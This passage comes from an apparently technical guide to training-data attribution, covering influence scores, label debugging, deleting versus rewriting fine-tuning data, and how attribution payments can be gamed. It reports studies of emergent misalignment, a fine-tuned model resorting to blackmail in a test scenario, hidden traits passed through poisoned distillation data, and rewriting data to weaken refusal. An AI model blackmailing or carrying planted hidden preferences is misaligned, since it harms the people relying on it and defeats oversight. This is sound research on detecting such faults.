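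Larger groups of examples can also be redundant. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed fine-tuning examples that showed particular traits, such as bold formatting, and retrained OLMo models. Most of the behaviours they targeted barely changed. Either the models learned the same traits from remaining examples that showed them less visibly, or the filters missed many of the responsible examples.

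For the error about Sydney, a pretraining search might return thousands of web pages with small positive scores. The developer could group them by shared features, such as mentioning Australia and Sydney but not Canberra. They could then run tail-patch steps on a random sample from this group and on pages about other countries and their largest cities. Comparing the results would show whether pages like those in the group still push the model towards the wrong answer. Pretraining a small stand-in model with and without the group would then test whether the pages help to create the error, provided the small model makes the same mistake.

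## Using scores to find and fix faulty training data

When developers find a fault in a model, attribution scores can help them decide which training examples to read first. The scores don't have to be as accurate for this as for explaining the model, because a person can check each example before changing it.

### A debugging procedure

Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs of vehicles keeps labelling vans as cars, and the developer suspects that some of the training labels are wrong. The search has seven steps:

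1. State the fault as a number. Here it could be the log-probability of "car" minus that of "van", averaged over photographs of vans. Measure it on models trained with several seeds before changing anything.
2. Build a query set from photographs whose labels someone has checked. Use half of them to compute the scores and keep the other half for measuring the repair.
3. Score every training example, with the sign set so that a high score predicts less confusion after the example is gone.
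4. Inspect examples without knowing their rank. Mix the top 1,000 with 200 from the bottom and 200 drawn at random, shuffle them, and mark each label right or wrong. The random group gives the overall error rate. If the bottom group has more errors than the top, the sign is probably reversed.
5. Intervene, preferably by correcting the wrong labels. Deletion is the fallback when nobody knows the right answer.
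6. Retrain from the same starting point with the same settings and several seeds.
7. Compare the result with a matched random control. Draw 1,000 photographs at random from the same classes, correct the wrong labels among them, and retrain. If the developer deletes examples instead, the control deletes equally many.

Hiding the ranks in step 4 matters because reviewers can easily find a reason to call a top-ranked example harmful. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that people who read the top examples differ in what they notice, miss patterns and tend to confirm what they expected.

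### Why a weak ranking can still save work

Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 labels, or 5%, are wrong. If the developer checked 1,000 random photographs, they would find about 50 of them. If the top 1,000 in the ranking contain 600, the developer would have to check about 12,000 random photographs to find as many. At 30 seconds per photograph, using the ranking cuts the work from 100 hours to about eight.

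The developer has still found only 24% of the errors. Correcting those 600 labels leaves 1,900 wrong ones and lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.8%. Deleting the top 1,000 photographs without checking them would also remove 400 that are correctly labelled, and these may be the unusual ones that the model can learn the most from.

This ranking is not very accurate, since the correlation between being in the top 1,000 and being mislabelled is 0.36. It is good enough for triage because the reviewer uses the scores only to choose what to check next, and a photograph that ranks high by mistake wastes 30 seconds. The sizes of the scores don't matter, effects don't need to add up, and the reviewer can see a wrong label whether or not it caused the confusion between vans and cars. A developer who deletes examples without checking them won't catch the ranking's mistakes.

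Reviewers can keep checking photographs in batches as long as the ranking finds errors at a better rate than chance. With 1,900 errors left among 49,000 unchecked photographs, a random batch of 1,000 would contain about 39. A second batch with 300 errors is well worth checking, but one with 45 suggests that the ranking is no longer useful.

### Self-influence and mislabelled examples

A developer who has no particular fault in mind, or no trusted queries, can use self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss:

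$$S(z)=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Deleting $z$ should raise the model's loss on $z$ by about $S(z)/n$, where $S(z)$ is the self-influence score. The score is high when the model can fit an example only by training on it, because the rest of the data leads to a different prediction. For the toy data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the undamped self-influences are 9, 4, 1 and 36, so the 10 stands out. A high score doesn't distinguish errors from correct but unusual data, so the 10 could be a typing error or a real measurement.

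Koh and Liang flipped 10% of a spam filter's training labels, then simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects the wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or checking in random order. In the handwritten-digit test by Bae and colleagues, a little over 40% of the images in the top fifth of a self-influence ranking were mislabelled, four times the base rate.

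Rankings based on trusted queries can also help. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Li and colleagues, where a fifth of the labels were wrong, deleting the top-ranked images without checking them improved test accuracy. Deleting unchecked examples is more likely to help when errors are that common.

All these experiments planted random label errors. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as labelling every small van as a car. If most small vans have the wrong label, the correctly labelled ones conflict with the rest of the data and get the high self-influence scores.

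### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Many faults in language models have no obvious correction, unlike a wrong label. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each fine-tuning example affected the probability of the right responses to 300 such questions. They then selected the 2.5% of examples estimated to help abstention most and the 2.5% estimated to harm it most.

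They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept each instruction and replaced the response with one that either declined to answer or encouraged answering. For each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. They did the same with random sets of the same size.

Across four models, deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples raised abstention in some cases and lowered it in others, and the changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the team replaced responses with ones that declined to answer.

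| Model | No change | Random examples | Supposedly helpful examples | Supposedly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The advantage over random examples ranges from 1.9 to 15.6 percentage points. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. OLMo2-7B's abstentions were correct 77.0% of the time before the team rewrote the supposedly harmful examples and 67.7% of the time afterward.

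### What the scores selected and what they failed to predict

An influence score predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight, but the interventions that changed weights failed. The scores also predict opposite effects for examples at the top and bottom of the ranking, yet rewriting the responses in either group strengthened abstention. So the ranking identified examples where changing the response had a large effect, but it poorly predicted the effect of changing their weight.

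A short calculation shows why rewriting can be so much stronger. Replacing the response turns the example $z$ into a new example $\tilde z$, which amounts to deleting one and adding the other. The predicted change in the behaviour $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathcal{I}(\tilde z,f)-\mathcal{I}(z,f)\right]$$

If the old response has a score of −2 and the new one a score of +10, deletion should raise $f$ by $2/n$ and rewriting by $12/n$. The ranking uses only the old response's score, so it can't predict how much a rewrite will change $f$. When Luo and colleagues scored the new responses on the unmodified model, they scored much higher than the originals, and the scores of the supposedly harmful examples went from negative to positive.

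The influence-selected examples may have worked better than random ones mostly because of their subject. Both ends of the ranking contained many questions with no good answer, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Teaching a model to decline such a request should affect abstention more than teaching it to decline a random instruction. To test this, the team trained a probe, a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, to recognise unanswerable questions, and rewrote the examples that it scored highest. These examples worked about as well as the influence-selected ones when rewritten to encourage answering, but much worse when rewritten to decline, probably because many of the original responses already declined.

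On OLMo2-1B, selecting training examples by EK-FAC also gave larger and more lasting effects than selecting them by TRAK, gradient similarity or loss. The comparison did not include searching the text or having a language model read the data, so a simpler way of finding unanswerable questions might have worked as well.

The results for refusing harmful requests were more mixed. The team replaced responses in OLMo2-7B's training data with ones that discouraged refusal. The model's score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they changed supposedly helpful examples, and to 0.63 when they changed random ones. On another benchmark, DAN, changing random examples lowered the score slightly more than changing either selected group. Rewriting supposedly helpful examples to encourage refusal halved the score on XSTest, which checks that a model doesn't refuse harmless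 requests, while rewriting random examples barely changed it.

### When deletion leaves the behaviour in place

Deletion also did little in the experiments on filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data, mentioned in the previous section. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. They scored the data for traits such as presenting both sides of every issue, or telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. The scores came from EK-FAC, the model's activations, or a language model that read every example. Removing the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retraining was generally no better than removing the same number at random, with refusal the main exception.

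The same methods had worked on an easier problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
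|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations, change during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activations, probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the data | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more risky examples than the method in the row below it but left twice as much misalignment. Either the risky examples differ in how much harm they do, or retraining noise is large. Even in this test, EK-FAC was barely better than random removal, so its failure on OLMo's broader traits is unsurprising. The language-model reader's failure on those traits is more informative, because the reader found nearly all the bad data in this test.

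Most of the traits also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned on coding problems alone. Their best guess is that OLMo had already learned these traits, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style responses brings them out. The evidence comes only from a small adapter trained on 1% of the full fine-tuning data, with 100 test questions per trait.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, compares deleting responses with replacing them. The team fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model learned to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the team instead used the responses in OLMo's data, which other models had written.

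The team then looked for the prompts responsible and found 734 where at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using the other models' responses for just these prompts removed the doubt about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The team saw the same pattern for blackmail when it tested 540 prompts that led to role-play. This is probably because the remaining Gemini responses still suggest the trait in milder ways, while a replacement response teaches the model something else. Rewriting may have outperformed deletion in the abstention experiments for the same reason.

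Google DeepMind concludes that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few particular examples but is a poor fit for traits that any large enough part of the data would produce.

Filtering can work when the goal is to remove knowledge rather than an assistant's manner. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove information about biological weapons risks. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject improved their answers to exam questions about it, but they still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. A model can pick up an assistant's manner from almost any conversation, but it probably can't work out facts about biological weapons from unrelated text.

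### Scoring examples against a concept

The choice of queries may explain some of the failures. If the query is a single harmful answer, its gradient reflects the answer's vocabulary and subject as well as its harmfulness. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice and some remarks on identity checks and free-speech law. The influence function linked this answer mainly to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

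Their method, Concept Influence, first finds a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that represents a trait such as "evil". It then uses the activation along that direction as the behaviour:

$$f(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

where $a(x;\theta)$ is the layer's activation on a query $x$. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same.

Two cheaper methods follow from rough approximations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix removes the curvature. Ignoring how parameter changes affect different inputs leaves only the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its own activations. Projection Difference approximates that gradient by comparing two responses to the training prompt, the one in the data, $y$, and the one the model would write itself, $y'$:

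$$v^\top\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$$

Vector Filter drops the second response and uses $v^\top a(x,y)$. It is the fastest, but it gives an evil response a high score even if the model would have written the same thing and has little to learn from it.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half ordinary and half faulty, with faults such as bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and asked a language model to rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores could make a model more evil than training on all of them. The methods that need less compute did well when the faulty data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths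 mistakes.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times leave out the work of fitting the inverse Hessian.

The ranking of methods changed on real data. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter did best overall. When trained on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest, the model also reached 67 on instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, so the fair comparison is with a random 5%.

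### Traits spread thinly through distillation data

In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's responses, and the student can inherit traits that no single response shows. Anthropic fine-tuned a student on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. This kind of transfer happens when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Google DeepMind saw traits pass between models with different starting points, so traits must also transfer in other ways. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes how to reproduce such transfers with openly available models, for example with responses from Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion.

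Training data can teach a fault even when inspection finds little in it to correct. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which the teacher model favoured gambles and sometimes made excuses for choosing them against the rules. One of the training sets contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so no answer in it broke a rule. Student models trained on such data could still learn to make excuses for breaking rules.

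Gradient methods may have an advantage over reading the documents when the signal is subtle. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda observe that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious in the documents, but that subtle signals spread across a dataset are much harder to trace. They studied datasets in which a teacher model with a hidden fondness, such as for Ronald Reagan, had answered ordinary prompts. Each poisoned response had a clean counterpart.

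The detailed figures are second-hand, taken from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a digest written by an AI model. Before any repair, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite subject 63% of the time. The table shows the effect of replacing 1% of the poisoned responses with their clean versions. SwapMagic is the team's new method.

| How the responses were chosen | Mentions after retraining |
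|---|---|
| Random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacement generally worked better than deletion here too. But the test is unusually easy for attribution methods, because each poisoned response has a clean counterpart and the effects of changing the data are simple to estimate. Barlark reports that the methods took a lot of computation and that early results in more realistic settings were negative.

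### Choosing between scores and a language-model reader

When the fault is visible in individual examples, the natural first step is to have a language model read the data, because this needs no gradients and the model can explain its choices. It can be expensive, since the model has to read every example again for each new behaviour, while EK-FAC fits the curvature once and reuses it. In the OLMo experiments, the language model was the most expensive scoring method and EK-FAC the second most expensive, though retraining took more time and money than scoring.

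The two also work well together. For the model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a reader can flag every pair that states a wrong capital, whatever its score. The developer can then use influence scores to look for less obvious causes among the unflagged pairs, such as questions that treat a country's largest city as its capital. Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" in a faulty pair is better than deleting the pair, because the model can also learn the right answer from the corrected version.

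### How much weight a score deserves

Scores need little validation if they are only used to choose which training examples to inspect. Reviewers can check a few hundred examples, some from the top of the ranking and some chosen at random, without knowing which are which. If the top-ranked examples are faulty more often, the ranking is worth using, even if its linear datamodeling score is low.

A score alone is poor grounds for deleting data. If someone has read an example and found it wrong, the error justifies correcting or deleting it. Otherwise, the developer should delete a batch, retrain with several seeds, and keep the deletion only if the resulting models do better on held-out queries than models retrained without a matched random batch. The developer should also test the model's other abilities, since some pretraining experiments suggest that large models benefit even from text that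 looks poor.

In research, a high score is a hypothesis that the example caused the behaviour. Retraining without the high-scoring examples can support that hypothesis, though a null result doesn't rule it out. Successfully changing the behaviour by rewriting the responses in those examples shows that new responses can change it, but leaves open whether the original responses caused it.

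## Reporting an attribution claim so that others can check it

The person who computes attribution scores also chooses the checkpoint, the damping, the query and the examples that readers see, and each choice can change the result. Wang and colleagues, for example, tripled one method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) by changing its damping. A researcher who tries ten settings and publishes the most striking list may not mean to mislead, but readers can't tell how many lists they threw away. The risk of selective reporting grows when money or blame depends on the scores, because someone then gains from a particular answer.

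### How people can move the scores

A small change to the query can change which training examples rank as most influential. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) trained the last layer of an image network on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers and computed influence from that layer alone. With full access to the network, they altered 200 test photographs too slightly for a person to notice, aiming to lower the scores of each photograph's three most influential training images. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average only two of the original top five training images remained in the top five, and the scores before and after were almost uncorrelated. Random changes of similar size had a much smaller effect, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

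Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such methods may be working correctly, since they describe how the network behaves at two slightly different inputs. They suggest training networks that respond more smoothly, but did not test whether this keeps influence scores from changing. A simple precaution is to recompute the scores for several harmless variations of the query and report how much of the top list stays the same.

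The person who trains the model can manipulate an attribution ranking by changing only the model's parameters, not the data or the query. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed image network, then searched for parameters that gave similar accuracy but put a chosen training image at the top of the ranking. This worked for 64% to 88% of the 50 random images they tried in each of three datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 3%. It worked less well when they computed the scores on test images not used in the search, so an outsider can make manipulation harder by choosing the queries after training ends.

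Accuracy can't reveal such changes, as another of their experiments shows. Multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression by a positive number leaves every predicted label the same but changes the gradients, which are proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong label. If that probability is 12% for one example and 73% for another, doubling the weights changes the probabilities to 1.8% and 88%, so the second goes from 6 times the first to 49 times.

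Yadav and colleagues propose two defences but do not test them. One is a cryptographic proof of honest training. The other is a check that the model is at a minimum of its loss. This check would detect the model with doubled weights, but it would also reject many honestly trained deep networks, because they aren't at a minimum.

People who supply data can also raise their own scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scheme that pays equal amounts for the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each test item, so a contributor's share is the fraction of those examples that they supplied. In most of the tests, one contributor supplied about 1% of the data and made small changes to it without changing the labels. In one version of the attack, the contributor knew what kind of data the developer used and how the developer trained the model.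 In the other, the contributor could only query an earlier model.

The contributor's share rose to between 1.85 and 6.44 times its original size. In the largest case, it went from 0.98% to 6.31% of all payments. The query-only attack exploits the fact that examples a model predicts badly tend to have large gradients. Random changes barely affected the share in two of three image tests. In the third, they raised it from 0.95% to 1.25%, compared with 1.76% for the query-only attack, so random changes might account for part of that attack's gain. The study leaves defences to later work.

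### When several organisations train one model

In federated learning, organisations train a shared model by each training on their own data and sending only the parameter changes to a central server. The server can estimate how much each participant improves the model, but its operators cannot inspect the examples behind an update.

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested what one of ten participants could gain by adding artificial images to its data. The images covered classes missing from the participant's data and pushed the model in the direction it was already moving. The participant needed the shared model, which every participant receives, and a ready-made image generator, but no access to the server or to anyone else's data.

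For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the participant's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and the participant moved from tenth place to second. In eight other combinations of model and data, the share rose from almost nothing to between 7.4% and 12.6%, and the participant moved from last place to between fourth and seventh. The near-zero starting shares exaggerate the change because the calculation subtracts the lowest value from everyone's before dividing up the credit. Changes in the shared model's accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +7.1 percentage points.

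The participant may deserve some of the extra credit if artificial images of missing classes improve the model. The scheme's rules need to specify whether to pay for such images. Gao and colleagues tested one defence that discards updates unlike the rest. Its precision and recall for finding the participant were at most 0.02, compared with 0.10 for picking a participant at random.

### When the developer wants to pay less

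A developer who pays for data has the opposite incentive. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as books whose authors had to be paid. An independent party computed the scores honestly from the developer's real model and the original data. The developer never saw the scores and only trained the model further, fine-tuning it on those 15 books and sometimes also making it unlearn the five free ones. In the table, the style column shows how often a language-model judge matched the model's text to the right book.

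| Further training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGRA | Next-token accuracy, authors' text | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning, weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning, stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

This is probably because a model's gradient is small on text it has learned well. Fine-tuning on the authors' books lowers those books' scores, and unlearning the free books raises the free books' scores. Both are ordinary operations, so a developer could cut the authors' payments without meaning to.

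Keating and colleagues conclude that the developer keeps the value of the books while paying less for them. Whether this is true depends on how value is measured, because accuracy on the authors' text fell by almost 20 percentage points in the most extreme case, and only the style score improved. The starting figure of $0.72 also does not show that the original scores were accurate. The authors' books made up three quarters of the collection and supplied three quarters of the prompts, so perfect and random attribution would both give them about $0.75.

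### Checking scores with fewer computers

An outsider usually has far less computing power than the developer. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) examines how an outsider could still check a full set of attribution scores. The obvious approach is to retrain on random subsets of the data and measure the squared error of the scores' predictions. The number of retraining runs needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the dataset.

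This check misses a simple fraud. If a developer pays in proportion to the scores and halves them all, the error rises, but the outsider doesn't know how low it could have been. The LDS wouldn't reveal the fraud either, because halving every score leaves the LDS unchanged. Karchmer and colleagues therefore compare the error of the proposed scores with the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. An existing algorithm estimates that minimum without finding the best scores. To check the gap between the two errors to within $\varepsilon$, the outsider needs a number of retraining runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. If the developer does some of the work and the outsider spot-checks it, the number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead.

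Fraud is hardest to detect when the scores are weak, as they usually are for deep networks. Suppose the best scores explain 10% of the variance in the retrained models' outputs, roughly what an LDS of 0.3 implies. Their squared error is then 0.90 of the variance. Halved scores miss half of every effect, which adds a quarter of the explained variance to the error and raises it to only 0.925. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.025$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 1,600, before any constant factors. If the best scores explained 82% of the variance, halving them would add 0.205 to the error, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ would be only about 24.

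The guarantee also applies only to the scores as a whole, not to each contributor's share. If 50,000 examples contribute equally to that 10%, each has a score of about 0.0014 standard deviations of the output. Someone could raise one of those scores to about 0.16, more than a hundred times its proper size, and add only 0.025 to the error. An honest developer can also fail the check, because scores from an influence function may be far from the best additive scores. The analysis assumes a fixed seed, so retraining noise would have to be handled separately.

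Other researchers want to verify the training itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that cryptographic proofs are substantially harder for training than for running a finished model, because training is long, often random and far more complex. In one approach, the developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a public leaderboard to which developers stream a record of their training runs. A verifier checks the run and looks up fingerprints of the data in a collection of known corpora, but the leaderboard does not check how developers score their evaluations.

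Proof of honest training would reveal whether someone had secretly altered a model's parameters, but it would not stop contributors from changing their data before training or a developer from openly fine-tuning the model in a way that lowers payments.

### What others need to repeat the work

Two results for the same method, model and dataset show why a paper should report its settings. *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.015. Vary and colleagues reached 0.464 with scores averaged over ten models and a batch size of 8 instead of 64. A reader who knew only the method, model and dataset could not explain the difference. The Bergson team had to choose its own batch size and an optimiser constant to which the results are sensitive, because the description of the earlier experiment it was following omitted both.

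An outsider also needs the files used to compute the scores, including checkpoints and the batch order if the method follows the training run. EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with checkpoints from throughout training and tools for reconstructing the data order, but many open models come only with final weights. Bergson's developers note that, for those models, trajectory-based methods work only on fine-tuning done by the user. If the training data is private, the developer can still publish an identifier and a score for each example and let an outside reviewer see the text.

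Open libraries make it easier for others to repeat a calculation. *dattri* (2024) introduced a library of attribution methods with a benchmark, and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version for much larger models. The table compares these with other public resources.

| Resource | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained-model outputs from Vary and colleagues | Outputs for 300 or 400 random halves of three datasets, with 20 or 40 seeds each, plus code and training settings | Accuracy on any other model or dataset |
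| *dattri* | Many methods behind one interface, trained models and several tests | Models too large for one graphics processor |
| *Bergson* | Readable configuration files, saved results from each step, built-in LDS and recall tests | The computing power for hundreds of retraining runs |
| dattri-LLM, from Liu and colleagues | Gradients captured from an existing training program, on models with up to 110 billion parameters | Whether scores at the largest sizes predict retraining |
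| DATE-LM, from Jiao and colleagues | Checkpoints, training scripts, simple baselines and a public leaderboard | Whether a good rank carries over to another task |

A shared benchmark also limits how much a researcher can gain by choosing a convenient test. One version of DATE-LM's toxicity test includes examples that resemble the harmful ones but pair toxic requests with safe answers. Attribution methods did much worse on this version, so a report that used only the easier one would overstate how well they work. But researchers can still keep adjusting a method until it does well on a public test set.

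### How much evidence each claim needs

The papers on manipulation and verification use their own criteria for an acceptable score rather than a rule from a journal, standards body or regulator. Such a rule may exist, so anyone who plans to use scores in a publication, contract or legal case should check whether one applies.

The table lists a suggested minimum for each of five common claims. The last column distinguishes what researchers have done or proposed from what is inferred from their results.

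| Claim | Minimum evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "These examples are worth inspecting" | Reviewers who don't know the ranks find more faults among the top examples than among random ones | Koh and Liang compared ranked with random checking. Hiding the ranks is an inference. |
| "This group supports this skill" | Over several seeds, models retrained without the group lose more of the skill than models retrained without a matched random group | Matlin and colleagues used random controls with unlearning. Requiring retraining is an inference. |
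| "Removing these changes the behaviour" | That exact removal, with several seeds, a matched random control, a text-search baseline and fresh queries | *Bergson* includes a random control, and Jiao and colleagues argue for simple baselines. Fresh queries are an inference. |
| "This document caused this output" | Repeating the same run without the document changes the output more than leaving out random documents does, and small changes to the query don't overturn the result | Ilyas and Engstrom retrained with a fixed seed, and Ghorbani and colleagues showed the effect of changing the query. The random documents are an inference. |
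| "This contributor is owed this share" | Scores with the right sizes as well as the right order, an independent check, tests of what each side could gain by gaming the scheme, and a written rule for duplicated contributions | Karchmer and colleagues propose the accuracy check, and Keating and colleagues call for tests of incentives. The rule for duplicates is an inference. |

One of Bergson's case studies comes close to the third standard. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity text, removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and retrained. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. The report would be more complete with more seeds and a text-search baseline.

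No study described above meets the last standard for a language model. More accurate scores would not be enough to meet it, because someone would still have to decide how to pay fifty contributors who supplied the same fact.

### A specimen report

This report is for the developer whose fine-tuned model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The study and its numbers are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
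|---|---|
| Claim | Deleting 200 chosen pairs from the fine-tuning data reduces the model's preference for "Sydney" over "Canberra". We make no claim about any single pair. |
| Interests | The team that fine-tuned the model computed the scores. It would gain if the fault lay in pairs from an outside supplier. |
| Behaviour | $\log p(\text{Sydney})-\log p(\text{Canberra})$, averaged over five phrasings that we fixed in advance. Lower is better. |
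| Change and training | Delete the 200 pairs together from 20,000, then repeat the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model with the same schedule and number of steps. |
| Method | EK-FAC on all linear layers at the final checkpoint, summed over the answer's tokens. Damping of 0.001, the best of five values on 30 random halves of the data that we did not use again. |
| Seeds | Scores averaged over five models. All tests use new seeds. |
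| Stability | The top 200 keeps 151 pairs with ten times more damping, 138 with ten times less, and 129 with five new phrasings. |
| LDS | 0.27 before noise correction and 0.30 after it (95% interval 0.25 to 0.35), from 70 random halves with two seeds each and 200 factual questions. |
| Baselines, corrected LDS | Gradient similarity 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19), BM25 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09). |
| Result of deletion, ten seeds each | Full data 1.10, random matched pairs deleted 1.05, BM25's top 200 deleted 0.70, EK-FAC's top 200 deleted 0.20. EK-FAC minus random: −0.85 (95% interval −1.13 to −0.57). |
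| Side effects | Accuracy on other capitals is 91% with the full data, 91% after random deletion and 90% after EK-FAC's deletion. |
| Failed queries | 23 of the 200 questions had no measurable signal and count as zero in the LDS. Another 14 had a negative LDS. For a second error, naming Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, deleting the top 200 pairs did no better than random deletion (difference −0.05, interval −0.33 to 0.23). |
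| Computation | 285 fine-tuning runs of one hour each. |
| Released files | Scores and identifiers for all pairs, configuration files, batch order, seeds, and the outputs of every retrained model. The supplier's contract keeps the text of 3,000 pairs private, but reviewers can read them on request. |

The deletion result supports the claim, which an LDS of 0.30 could not do by itself. The original model assigns "Sydney" about three times the probability of "Canberra". After the deletion the ratio falls to about 1.2, so the 200 pairs account for much of the preference but not all of it. The same procedure failed on Istanbul, so it can't be assumed to work on other errors without testing it again.

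An outsider can test the main claim without repeating all 285 runs. If the behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, comparing the means of three runs without EK-FAC's pairs and three without random pairs gives a difference with a standard error of about 0.24. A true difference of 0.85 would be about 3.5 times the standard error, so six hours of computation should be enough to show whether most of the reported effect is real.
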